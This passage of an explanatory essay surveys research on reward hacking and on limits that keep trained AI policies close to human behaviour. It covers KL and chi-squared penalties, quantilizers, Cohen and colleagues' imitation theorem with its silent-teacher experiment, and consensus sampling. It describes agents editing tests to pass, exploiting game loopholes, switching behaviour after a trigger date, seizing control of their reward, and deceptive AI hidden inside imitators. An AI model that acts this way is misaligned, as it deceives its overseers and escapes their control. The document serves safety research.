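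With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn a huge proxy reward by behaving normally on almost every task and rarely choosing an output with an enormous error. Suppose that under the base policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy chooses outputs with errors above t on a fraction 10/t of tasks and otherwise acts like the base policy. The last column of the table shows the same strategy with a light-tailed error, which exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ.

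| t | Share of tasks with an error above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, all three policies raise the average proxy reward by about 15. If the error is unrelated to the true value, none of this gain is real improvement. The policy in the last row has a divergence of only 0.02 nats, so its KL penalty would be 0.002 with β = 0.1. By comparison, a coding agent that only stops asking for help has a divergence of 0.36 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy achieves arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

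Light-tailed error removes this loophole. In the light-tailed case, the recipe adds about 10 to the average error and requires about 10 nats of KL divergence, however large t is. Any method of adding 10 requires at least 7.6 nats. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value rise without limit. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects for both higher error and higher true value. When the two follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value.

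#### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger reward model would overrate. A policy that used the best text from this search on 1% of tasks would diverge by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for that much divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

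If reward models have light tails, heavy tails don't explain why Gao's gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think they fell because the errors depend on the true value. They give an example in which the proxy scores excellent and terrible responses exactly but scores mediocre ones with a lot of noise. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and the noise is light-tailed. But the very highest scores nearly all go to mediocre responses whose scores were raised by noise, so selecting strongly enough for a high proxy score returns the average quality to where it started.

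The heavy-tail result is therefore more a warning about future rewards than a description of current ones. Kwa and colleagues note that training may never find the policies in their proof, and that a reward with an upper limit rules them out. A coding agent has such a reward if its tests either pass or fail. Trading profits have no fixed upper limit, and capping the reward of an agent that earns them would give it no reason to care about very large gains or losses.

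The same arithmetic applies to harm, which can be unbounded even when the reward is bounded. If the base policy's hidden harms are heavy-tailed, a policy can do far more harm on average than the base policy while barely diverging from it. A KL limit alone can't rule this out, but a quantilizer's guarantee does.

Kwa and colleagues also analyse a system that picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer. When the proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value of the chosen outputs to that of the base policy. A quantilizer with a very small q would therefore achieve no more true value than the base policy, even though its guarantee on harm would still hold.

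### Tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line at the top of a hill, but the proxy rewards it for being as far to the right as possible. The reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. The agent leaned forward and fell over.
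- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the designer wants a high score without a known trick. The agent used the trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers where it kept earning points.

People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations of the three tasks. Carey built each quantilizer by keeping only the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards and training a policy to imitate them. The quantilizers had better true performance than the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, imitating the best 1% of demonstrations worked much better than imitating all of them, while less selective quantilizers improved little on plain imitation.

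Theory had suggested a different order, because only Video Pinball limits the hidden benefits, as a quantilizer's guarantee requires. A shortage of data is one likely reason for the mismatch, since the best 1% of the pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 demonstrations in Hopper. The policies also only approximated the distributions in the theory.

Carey's theory also requires the people giving demonstrations to get right, on average, whatever the designer leaves out of the reward. The experiments support quantilizing over maximising a bad proxy, but they give little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation. They are also small and date from 2019, so they can't show how a quantilizer would perform with a modern language model.

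### Limiting the situations a policy reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes two changes to the usual KL penalty. The first is to measure divergence over the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes there. The second is to use chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward, with some coefficient r above zero, across the base policy's behaviour. They require this because designers choose a proxy that seems to match their goal in the behaviour they can imagine. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The coding example fits this definition. If each edited test suite does 10 units of hidden harm and each attempted fix is given the average score of 0.6, the proxy's correlation with the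 true reward is 0.63, but the agent that maximises the proxy has a true reward of −9, compared with 0.41 for people.

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[ π(x) / π₀(x) ] − 1, where x comes from π.

Here x is a situation and the action taken in it, and the probabilities are how often each policy visits that pair. For the agent that always edits the tests, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 999. For the three policies that exploited a heavy-tailed error, the chi-squared divergence is roughly 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000, rising as their KL divergence falls.

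The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which also has a standard deviation of 1.
2. Moving from the base policy to π can raise the average of that remainder by at most √χ². (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.)
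3. The rest of the gain in proxy reward must come from the true reward, so

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

For an agent that always tries to fix the bug, this formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.09 in the original units, and the actual gain is 0.19. For an agent that always edits the tests, the formula allows a loss of up to 14.5, and the actual loss is 9.4.

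To use the formula, developers have to estimate r, and rare hacks make this difficult. If they carefully check 100 of the base policy's tasks, there is a 90% chance that none of them involves an edited test. In that case, the proxy and the true reward would appear to agree perfectly, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

A chi-squared limit is still stricter than a comparable KL limit. If each limit is set to the largest divergence a 0.1-quantilizer can have, the KL limit would let another policy take a one-in-a-million action on one task in five. The chi-squared limit, which is 9, would allow this on only 0.3% of tasks.

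#### Small changes that add up

Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes to show why divergence should be measured over the situations a policy reaches. The policy sets insulin doses, and the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. The policy learns to give slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, so every dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the average divergence per decision would be very small in this case. A KL budget for the whole task would be stricter.

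They tested each kind of limit on this task and four others. In the traffic task, a few automated cars are supposed to reduce everyone's travel time, and the proxy is average speed, which the cars can raise by blocking a slip road. In the pandemic task, the proxy ignores the political cost of restrictions. The chatbot task uses a weak reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as the true reward. In the tomato-watering game, the robot also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the plants then seem to be watered. The table shows the true reward, so higher numbers are better.

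| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
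| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

(A chatbot that gives a single response reaches no new situations, so the two kinds of limit are the same there.)

All the limits prevented the disasters caused by optimising the proxy without one. In the glucose task, there was a large improvement when the limit measured situations and none when it did not. Switching from KL to chi-squared usually mattered less, except in the tomato game. For the chatbot, the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the pandemic task, a KL limit on situations alone gave the best result, −10.24.

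Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. Developers usually don't know it, though the limits on situations also worked over a wider range of strengths. These limits are harder to apply because nobody can directly calculate how often a policy reaches each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' situations apart and used its output to estimate how much they differed.

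Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that Laidlaw's method still trusts one particular proxy. They instead train the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and report better worst-case results in all five of their environments. Their penalty is also based on the chi-squared divergence, so their method refines Laidlaw's. Both guarantees apply only to policies that avoid anything the base policy never does.

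### Other remedies

Several experiments from 2026 compare limits on divergence with other ways to prevent reward hacking. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) limit how a model's parameters can change. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its parameters move. During reinforcement learning, they allow changes only in those directions.

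The test used a model with 3 billion parameters and mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving them. The table shows the true reward, measured with the loophole removed. Gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware training are existing methods that favour solutions where small changes to the parameters make little difference.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
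|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Trusted directions (five) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

All the runs, including those that collapsed, used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. The experiment shows that this weak penalty did not prevent the hacking, but Deng and colleagues did not try stronger ones. They describe the study as preliminary. Their method also had the benefit of clean training examples, which showed the model how to do the task honestly.

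The failure of gradient regularisation conflicts with the results of Ackermann and colleagues, who developed its use against reward hacking. They argue that hacks tend to be sharp peaks, where a small change in the response would lose the reward. In their experiments, penalising sharpness worked better than a KL penalty, whether the reward came from a learned reward model, a rule-based mathematics reward or a language-model judge. But they acknowledge that it may not help where the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region. A loophole that works in much the same way on every problem may create such a region, which would explain Deng's result.

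#### Correcting the reward

Other researchers correct the proxy reward instead of limiting how far the policy diverges. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares remedies on a programming task in which the researchers can detect hacking. All the remedies brought the hacking rate below 20%, but only two preserved performance on the real task. One removed hacks from the fine-tuning examples, and the other deducted a fixed amount of reward whenever the model cheated. As the deduction increased, one model's hacking rate on a separate set of programming problems fell from 38% to 15%. Both remedies require a reliable way to detect hacks.

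Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for hacks during training. A language model regularly reads the policy's responses and writes new penalties for faults that the reward model seems to encourage. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside tests. Adding the penalties allowed training to continue for longer and gave better results.

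Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs experts should check before training begins. A sample of the base policy's typical outputs seldom includes the rare ones that the proxy overrates, which makes checking such a sample inefficient and estimating Laidlaw's r from it misleading. They choose outputs that a policy would produce after optimising the flawed proxy, with extra weight on the rarer ones. In a simplified model where bad outputs have a total probability of ε, checking typical outputs takes roughly 1/ε times as many labels as their method. On clinical notes and on a test of whether a model flatters its users, correcting the proxy with the chosen outputs reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with typical ones did not.

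A KL penalty can also hinder honest improvement. Among responses that earn reward, it pulls the ratio of hacks to honest work back towards that of the base policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case in which training without a penalty had reduced this ratio below the base policy's. A penalty with β = 0.3 undid this improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Which errors each limit handles

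The table assumes a trusted base policy and a limit of moderate strength.

| Error in the proxy | KL penalty on actions | Quantilizer choosing whole plans | Chi-squared limit on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed noise unrelated to true value | True reward keeps rising | True reward rises | True reward rises |
| Noise concentrated on mediocre work | Helps only if training stops near the peak | Limits harm, but the gain may vanish | Limits the loss, but the gain may vanish |
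| Huge overestimates of very rare actions | Can fail at any KL budget | Expected harm at most 1/q times the base policy's | Limits the loss if the errors have a finite spread under the base policy |
| Harm from many small departures | Can fail if it limits only the average per decision | Same limit on harm | Limits the loss if the harm shows in the situations reached |

None of these limits can distinguish a hack from a legitimate success when the base policy produces both equally often, as people do on the very hard bugs. In that case, developers have to detect the hack or change the reward.

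## Whether the limit works when a learned model stands in for the human

A limit on divergence is only as good as the base policy it refers to. Developers can't have a person supply a probability for every action an agent might take, so they use a model trained to predict what people do. A policy kept close to this model may not be close to the people. Cohen and colleagues examined this problem in a 2024 paper whose title contains the principle behind a KL limit, "don't do anything I wouldn't do". They argue that the principle becomes unreliable when an imitator replaces the "I", even if the imitator reasons extremely carefully.

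### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Behavioural cloning makes KL(human ‖ imitator) small, and a KL budget keeps KL(agent ‖ imitator) small. Developers want KL(agent ‖ human) to be small, but the other two don't guarantee this.

Cohen and colleagues prove it with a coin. Suppose the human's coin never lands heads, while the imitator's coin and the agent's coin each land heads once in 200 tosses. The three divergences are then:

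- KL(human ‖ imitator) = −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, so the imitator has almost perfect training results.
- KL(agent ‖ imitator) = 0, so the agent is well within any budget.
- KL(agent ‖ human) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the human never does.

The agent in this example is no worse than the imitator, but an agent rewarded for heads could land them far more often. If it always landed heads, its divergence from the imitator would be ln 200, or 5.3 nats. If developers could measure divergence from the human instead, no finite limit would allow a single head. Measuring from the imitator removes that protection if the imitator gives heads any probability at all.

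### Situations without precedent

The main theorem in the 2024 paper implies that, in new situations, even a better imitator can't close this gap by learning that the human never lands heads. The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which combines many models of the human by weighting each according to how well it has predicted the human so far and averaging their predictions. The models are all the programs a computer could run, and a program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical version of the preference for simple explanations, and no real computer can carry it out.

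Suppose a coding agent has a base policy that learned from programmers' work up to the end of 2026. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the programmers well. Write a longer version that makes the same predictions until the first task dated 2027, and from then on predicts that the programmers will do whatever earns the most reward.
2. The two versions have made identical predictions about everything in the data, so no amount of it favours one over the other. The longer version has a lower weight only because of its extra length.
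3. The extra length has to cover a description of the event (here, a date in 2027), a description of the reward, a planning procedure and a number that sets how much reward to aim for. Call the total n bits.
4. When 2027 arrives, the imitator therefore gives at least a 1 in 2ⁿ chance to the idea that programmers now maximise reward. An agent that starts maximising reward at that point diverges from the imitator by at most n × ln 2 nats, however long it continues.

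If n were 20, the imitator would assign this idea a probability of at least one in a million, and the agent could switch using about 14 nats of its budget. Until then, it could imitate the base policy without using any of the budget. The calculation doesn't depend on what the programmers actually do in 2027.

Cohen and colleagues worry about this because they think near-maximal reward is a warning sign. A sufficiently capable agent might get it by taking control of whatever issues the reward and stopping people from interfering. A limit that allows near-maximal reward would then fail to prevent the behaviour it is most needed to prevent.

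The theorem is less alarming for short tasks than the 20-bit example suggests. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of n small, since it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But 125 characters of ordinary code take up 1,000 bits, which would raise the upper limit on the nats needed for a change of behaviour to 693. An agent writing one answer would normally have a far smaller budget. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens with an allowance of 0.01 nats for each has a budget of 1,000 nats, and the theorem allows it to use most of that on a single change of behaviour.

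#### Why more data helps so slowly

More data affects the theorem only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened. Once the imitator has seen how programmers behave in 2027, the agent has to wait for some other new event, which may take more bits to describe. To illustrate this, Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life.

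Simple new events never run out, because the agent can always wait for a particular step number. Writing down a step number T takes roughly log₂ T bits, so doubling the data adds only about one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the budget that is enough for a switch. Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 100, have very short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

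This result is limited because the simplest event still to come may be so far off that the agent never reaches it. The slow growth from ordinary step numbers doesn't have this limitation, and it is already discouraging. Cohen and colleagues also point to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still keep encountering unprecedented road conditions.

#### Other measures of distance

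Total variation distance would be a worse limit than KL divergence. It measures the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, the coding agent could do whatever scores best on a tenth of its tasks, even if people never did that and the imitator were perfect. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more common are those that maximise the reward.

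A quantilizer that picks whole plans is safer. If the imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance to a plan that maximises reward, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose that plan with a probability of at most one in 100,000. Pure imitation is safer still, because it keeps the chance at one in a million. The theorem is therefore compatible with Cohen and Hutter's defence of systems that only imitate.

### The teacher who said nothing

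Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model has a similar weakness. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that had only been pretrained, wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. A small program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive the student sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation stopped after 256 tokens.

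The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for divergence at each token, but couldn't find a setting that worked. A small penalty stopped restraining the agent as soon as it found a high-scoring strategy, and a large one kept it from learning anything. They instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, and raised that budget gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but left out one of those four because it earned much less reward than the others.

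The agents with a limit of 20 nats learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student's replies were then empty too, and the scoring program rated each one as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty messages use very few tokens, so the agents could collect this reward many times in one conversation. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. The agents with a limit of 10 nats couldn't change the spacing or make every reply empty without exceeding it, but they used almost all of their 10 nats to move towards silence.

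Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start. After a few empty exchanges, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so the agent could continue with very little further divergence. This matches the theorem, in which the agent diverges once to switch behaviour and then hardly at all to continue it. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit on total divergence, agents limited to 10 nats sent empty messages about as often as before, and those limited to 20 nats sent them more often. Halving the average divergence per token therefore did not make the behaviour more normal, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total instead.

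They also had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of conversations. The table shows which version it preferred and how often.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

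#### What the experiment left unverified

The theorem depends on near-optimal behaviour being simple because it can be described as "whatever earns the most reward". Silence probably did earn close to the most reward available, but it is simple for a different reason. Cohen and colleagues say they have therefore not verified this part of their argument. They also acknowledge that Mixtral is not explicitly a Bayesian imitator, that Mixtral and their training were both too weak to show the failure they predict, and that the result was bad but not catastrophic.

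Cohen and colleagues also did not measure how far the agents were from people. If the teacher stayed silent in one real conversation in 22,000, an agent that always did the same would diverge from people by about 10 nats. They find it implausible that silent teachers are even that common, so they guess that the agents were further from people than from Mixtral. That seems likely, but web text does contain broken transcripts and blank lines.

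The experiment shows clearly that a fairly tight budget can allow a large and unwelcome change. It is weaker evidence that the learned base policy caused that change. A wrong reward can cause over-optimisation even when the base policy is trustworthy, and the score for positive sentiment was a poor measure of teaching. Separating the two causes would require an estimate of how often real teachers behave this way.

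#### Replies to the paper

On LessWrong, one commenter on Cohen and colleagues' paper questioned whether imitation is the weak point, since anyone who can generalise from past rewards to a new situation can probably generalise from past behaviour too. Another replied that reward generalises further, because a person can confidently reward an AI system for winning at chess or curing malaria even if it took steps the person would not have taken.

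The reply is persuasive about recognising success, but it doesn't remove the problem. A working cure for malaria is easy to reward, yet the reward may ignore harm done in finding it. That risk is why developers wanted a limit based on human behaviour, but the limit can't guide the system's steps where people's behaviour gives no guidance about them.

Another commenter compared the silent teacher to the doctored images that fool image classifiers. In both cases, a search finds something that is close by the chosen measure but looks wrong to a person. The commenter suggested that a model's output should look normal both token by token and in summary. A summary of the teacher's conversation would have looked very odd, but the commenter noted that someone would need to test whether the model gives odd summaries a low probability.

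### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy in the 2024 paper is to change the base policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely the human is to take each action. It keeps a weighted set of models of the human, as the Bayesian imitator does, but uses them differently:

1. It sets aside models with very little weight. A model stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
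2. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any remaining model gives.
3. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the human to choose the action.

In the invented example below, a coding agent finds a kind of damaged database that no programmer in its data has faced. Three models of the programmers remain plausible, with weights of 50%, 40% and 10%.

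| Action | Model A (50%) | Model B (40%) | Model C (10%) | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the backup | 60% | 50% | 70% | 57% | 50% |
| Repair the files by hand | 40% | 50% | 28% | 42.8% | 28% |
| Delete the data | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Ask a person | – | – | – | – | 22% |

A Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average of its models' probabilities, so an agent could delete the data every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of ln 500, or about 6.2 nats. If the base policy used the lowest of these probabilities instead, the divergence would be infinite.

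If the true model of the human is among those that remain, the lowest probability any of them gives an action can't be higher than the human's own probability of taking it. The agent's divergence from this imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so limiting the first also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues describe the new principle as "don't do anything I might never do", because the agent can't take an action if any plausible model gives it zero probability.

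The true model could drop out through bad luck, but the chance that this ever happens is at most α divided by the true model's starting weight. If α is a thousandth of that weight, the chance is at most 0.1%.

#### How often it asks

An imitator that asked at every step would be perfectly safe but useless. The 2021 paper proves that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add the results over all time, the expected total is finite. The probability must therefore fall towards zero, although the requests may never stop completely. For example, an imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

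The proven limit is far too high to be useful in practice. In a demonstration in the same paper, an imitator learns how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million models, with α set at 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula limits the sum of cubes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left.

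The 2021 paper also proves an upper limit on the probability of any bad event when the imitator acts without a reward. An event that would have been very unlikely with the human in charge remains unlikely, but the limit shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's probability under the human. Squaring an already tiny probability therefore lowers the limit only about eightfold. Unlike most earlier theory, the result covers tasks that never restart, such as a salesperson's relationship with a client, where the learner can't start again after a mistake.

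#### Obstacles to building it

No practical version of this imitator existed when Cohen and colleagues proposed using it as a base policy. Running every plausible program is impossible, and even an approximation would need to run many models for each decision. The set must also contain the true model, which is unrealistic when the model is of a person. Developers also have to choose α without knowing the true model's starting weight. Setting α too high may exclude the true model, while setting it too low keeps strange models in the set and makes the imitator query the human constantly.

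Robotics researchers have built simpler versions of the idea. In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 system by Menda and colleagues that trains several imitators and hands control to an expert when the imitators disagree too much, which made it more robust. But a handful of networks might all miss the same possibility. Cohen and colleagues call such an ensemble a possible step forward and are reluctant to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

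The same design might help with deceptive planners hidden inside an imitator. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the 2021 paper, proposes that the imitator ask for help whenever plausible models disagree. A model that behaved like a human until some event and then tried to seize control could not act alone, because the true model would give its plan a low probability. Such a model could still cause unnecessary requests for help.

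### Later approaches

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a more practical method from a similar idea. It combines k existing models, of which developers believe at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. The method draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for that output) / (average of all k probabilities).

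If the method rejects an output, it tries again, and after R rejected outputs it gives no answer. When s = 1, the formula uses the lowest probability, as the imitator that asks for help does. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, so R multiplies the risk in this limit as 1/q does for a quantilizer.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures. One of three sources secretly encoded a credit card number in each picture, so choosing a source at random would have leaked a number a third of the time. Consensus sampling leaked none in 30 attempts at any setting. It gave no answer 37% of the time when R was 1, but always answered when R was 4. However, the two safe sources were the same image model, so they agreed far more closely than separately trained models would.

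The main difficulty with language models is getting them to agree. Two safe models may phrase a long answer differently, and Kalai and colleagues warn that their overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, leaving the method unable to return one. It works better for yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified answers. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so risks can build up over a long task.

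Models trained on similar text may also share a weakness. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to be less useful against instructions that break the safeguards of many models at once than against a fault planted in one. The weakness in the 2024 theorem seems closer to a shared one, because every open-minded imitator must leave some probability for simple behaviour in a new situation. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also finds that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken consensus sampling, and proposes tracking which models cause outputs to be rejected and excluding those models.

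Developers could also make the reward model cautious instead of the base policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to avoid overrating responses, then trains a policy on it with no KL penalty. The policy moved a long way from its starting point and still did well in comparisons with human responses. Training on the ordinary reward model without a penalty led to reward hacking. This approach avoids relying on an imitator's predictions about people, but it has a similar problem, because the reward model has to score cautiously when responses are unlike any in its training data.

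### Quantilizing a model of people

A quantilizer also needs a base policy, and the obvious choice is a generative model, which produces new examples of the kind of data it learned from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a possible method in which developers ask a language model to write as a good person explaining how they intend to do a task, draw many answers and keep the best. Even a single answer might be written as someone who only believes they are good, but the result should usually be about as safe as a person.

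The danger grows when developers ask for results beyond human ability. Selecting the best of many answers might first produce the work of an excellent biologist, and then of the same biologist on the best day of their life. With still stronger selection, the most likely source of such good work may be a deceptive AI system pretending to be a biologist, which the language model can also imitate.

Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the writer being an AI system of this kind, and that such a system always meets the required standard. The share of accepted answers that come from the AI system then depends on how often people meet the standard.

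| People who meet the standard | Accepted answers from the AI system |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The quantilizer's guarantee still holds in the last row but no longer offers any protection. Only about one answer in a million meets the standard, so q is about a millionth, and the guarantee allows a million times the base policy's expected harm. The cause is much the same as in the 2024 theorem. An imitator must assign some probability to sources other than ordinary people, and strong selection makes answers from those sources the usual result. A better imitator wouldn't necessarily help, since AI systems do write some of the text that models now learn from.

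*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also points out that selection takes a lot of computation. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives only ten bits of optimisation, and each further bit doubles the number of answers needed. It concludes that developers might do better to train a larger model for longer. One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than ordinary optimisers, not safer than the generative model itself, and that an unsafe base distribution is a more serious problem than the safety lost through selection.

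Another commenter suggested raising the standard gradually. Developers would ask for the work of a fairly good biologist, add the answers to the training data and repeat, so that the model's answers to that request slowly improved. This might avoid a sudden jump from a human source to an artificial one. The essay's writer answered that there could just as well be a continuous path from an average person to a dangerous system. Each round would also make the base policy imitate its own earlier answers more and people less, so the evidence that people are safe would apply to it less.

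## What staying close to human behaviour costs

A limit on how far an AI system can diverge from human behaviour protects people only if developers use it, and they have commercial reasons not to. A coding agent trained to stay close to human behaviour will usually pass fewer tests than one trained on test results without that limit. Developers must then accept the lower performance or make up for it in another way, which may create new dangers.

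### Comparing equally useful systems

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks the comparison should be between equally useful systems. Suppose a company needs an agent that can repair a certain share of its bugs. A moderately capable model could do this after a lot of reinforcement learning, but a model trained with very little would have to be much smarter. Greenblatt believes much of the danger from an AI system comes from how smart it is, so avoiding reinforcement learning could make the agent more dangerous.

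A more intelligent imitator isn't automatically more useful, which strengthens his case. A larger model trained on the same programmers predicts them better, including their failed repairs. To benefit from the larger model, developers would have to ask it to imitate an exceptional programmer. If they ask for work that almost no person could do, they face the problem of the deceptive AI system posing as a brilliant biologist.

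Greenblatt therefore asks which kinds of reinforcement learning to avoid. He worries most about training that teaches strategies people wouldn't think of and don't understand, and about rewards for results that models can fake and often do fake. He is less concerned about a person reading a whole attempt and rating it, although this can teach a model to flatter, or to lie when that raises its rating. Some risky lessons seem unavoidable, because a useful agent has to be competent and know something about its own abilities.

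He expects developers to do too much of the dangerous training and perhaps too little of the safer kind. Good step-by-step feedback may take a huge amount of skilled human labour, and building a bigger model is easier. His analysis leaves out the cost of training that bigger model, and this cost gives companies another reason to choose reinforcement learning.

Some supporters of restraint argue that if the first priority is to keep AI systems below a dangerous level of ability, the weaker systems that result from avoiding reinforcement learning are a benefit rather than a loss to make up for. This seems right where developers can agree on a limit on ability. Without that agreement, a better way to build capable imitators could backfire, because a competitor could add reinforcement learning to the result.

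#### Rewarding the process

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in 2023 for training small models with a restricted kind of reward. He expected developers to improve a model's work by having it reason at length and divide tasks into parts, and then to train the model to produce the improved work directly. They could use imitation for this last step, but he thought that would significantly reduce performance and introduce odd artefacts.

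Christiano preferred process-based reinforcement learning, also called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), in which the reward for an action depends on an overseer's judgement of the action, not on its consequences. With a coding agent, for example, a reviewer would score each proposed edit before anyone ran the tests. An edit that made the tests pass would get no reward unless the reviewer approved of it. Christiano thought this was about as safe as imitation, and he would choose a smaller model trained this way over a larger imitator.

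A critic in the same discussion thought changing the objective was more likely to cause problems than enlarging the imitator, though neither seemed very likely to. The critic also noted that an overseer may discuss a proposal with many people and AI assistants before scoring it, so the agent could learn to make proposals that influence the discussion. Neither the critic nor Christiano offered an experiment, and Christiano said he would quickly change his mind if process-based training turned out to increase the risk of deceptive alignment at a given level of ability.

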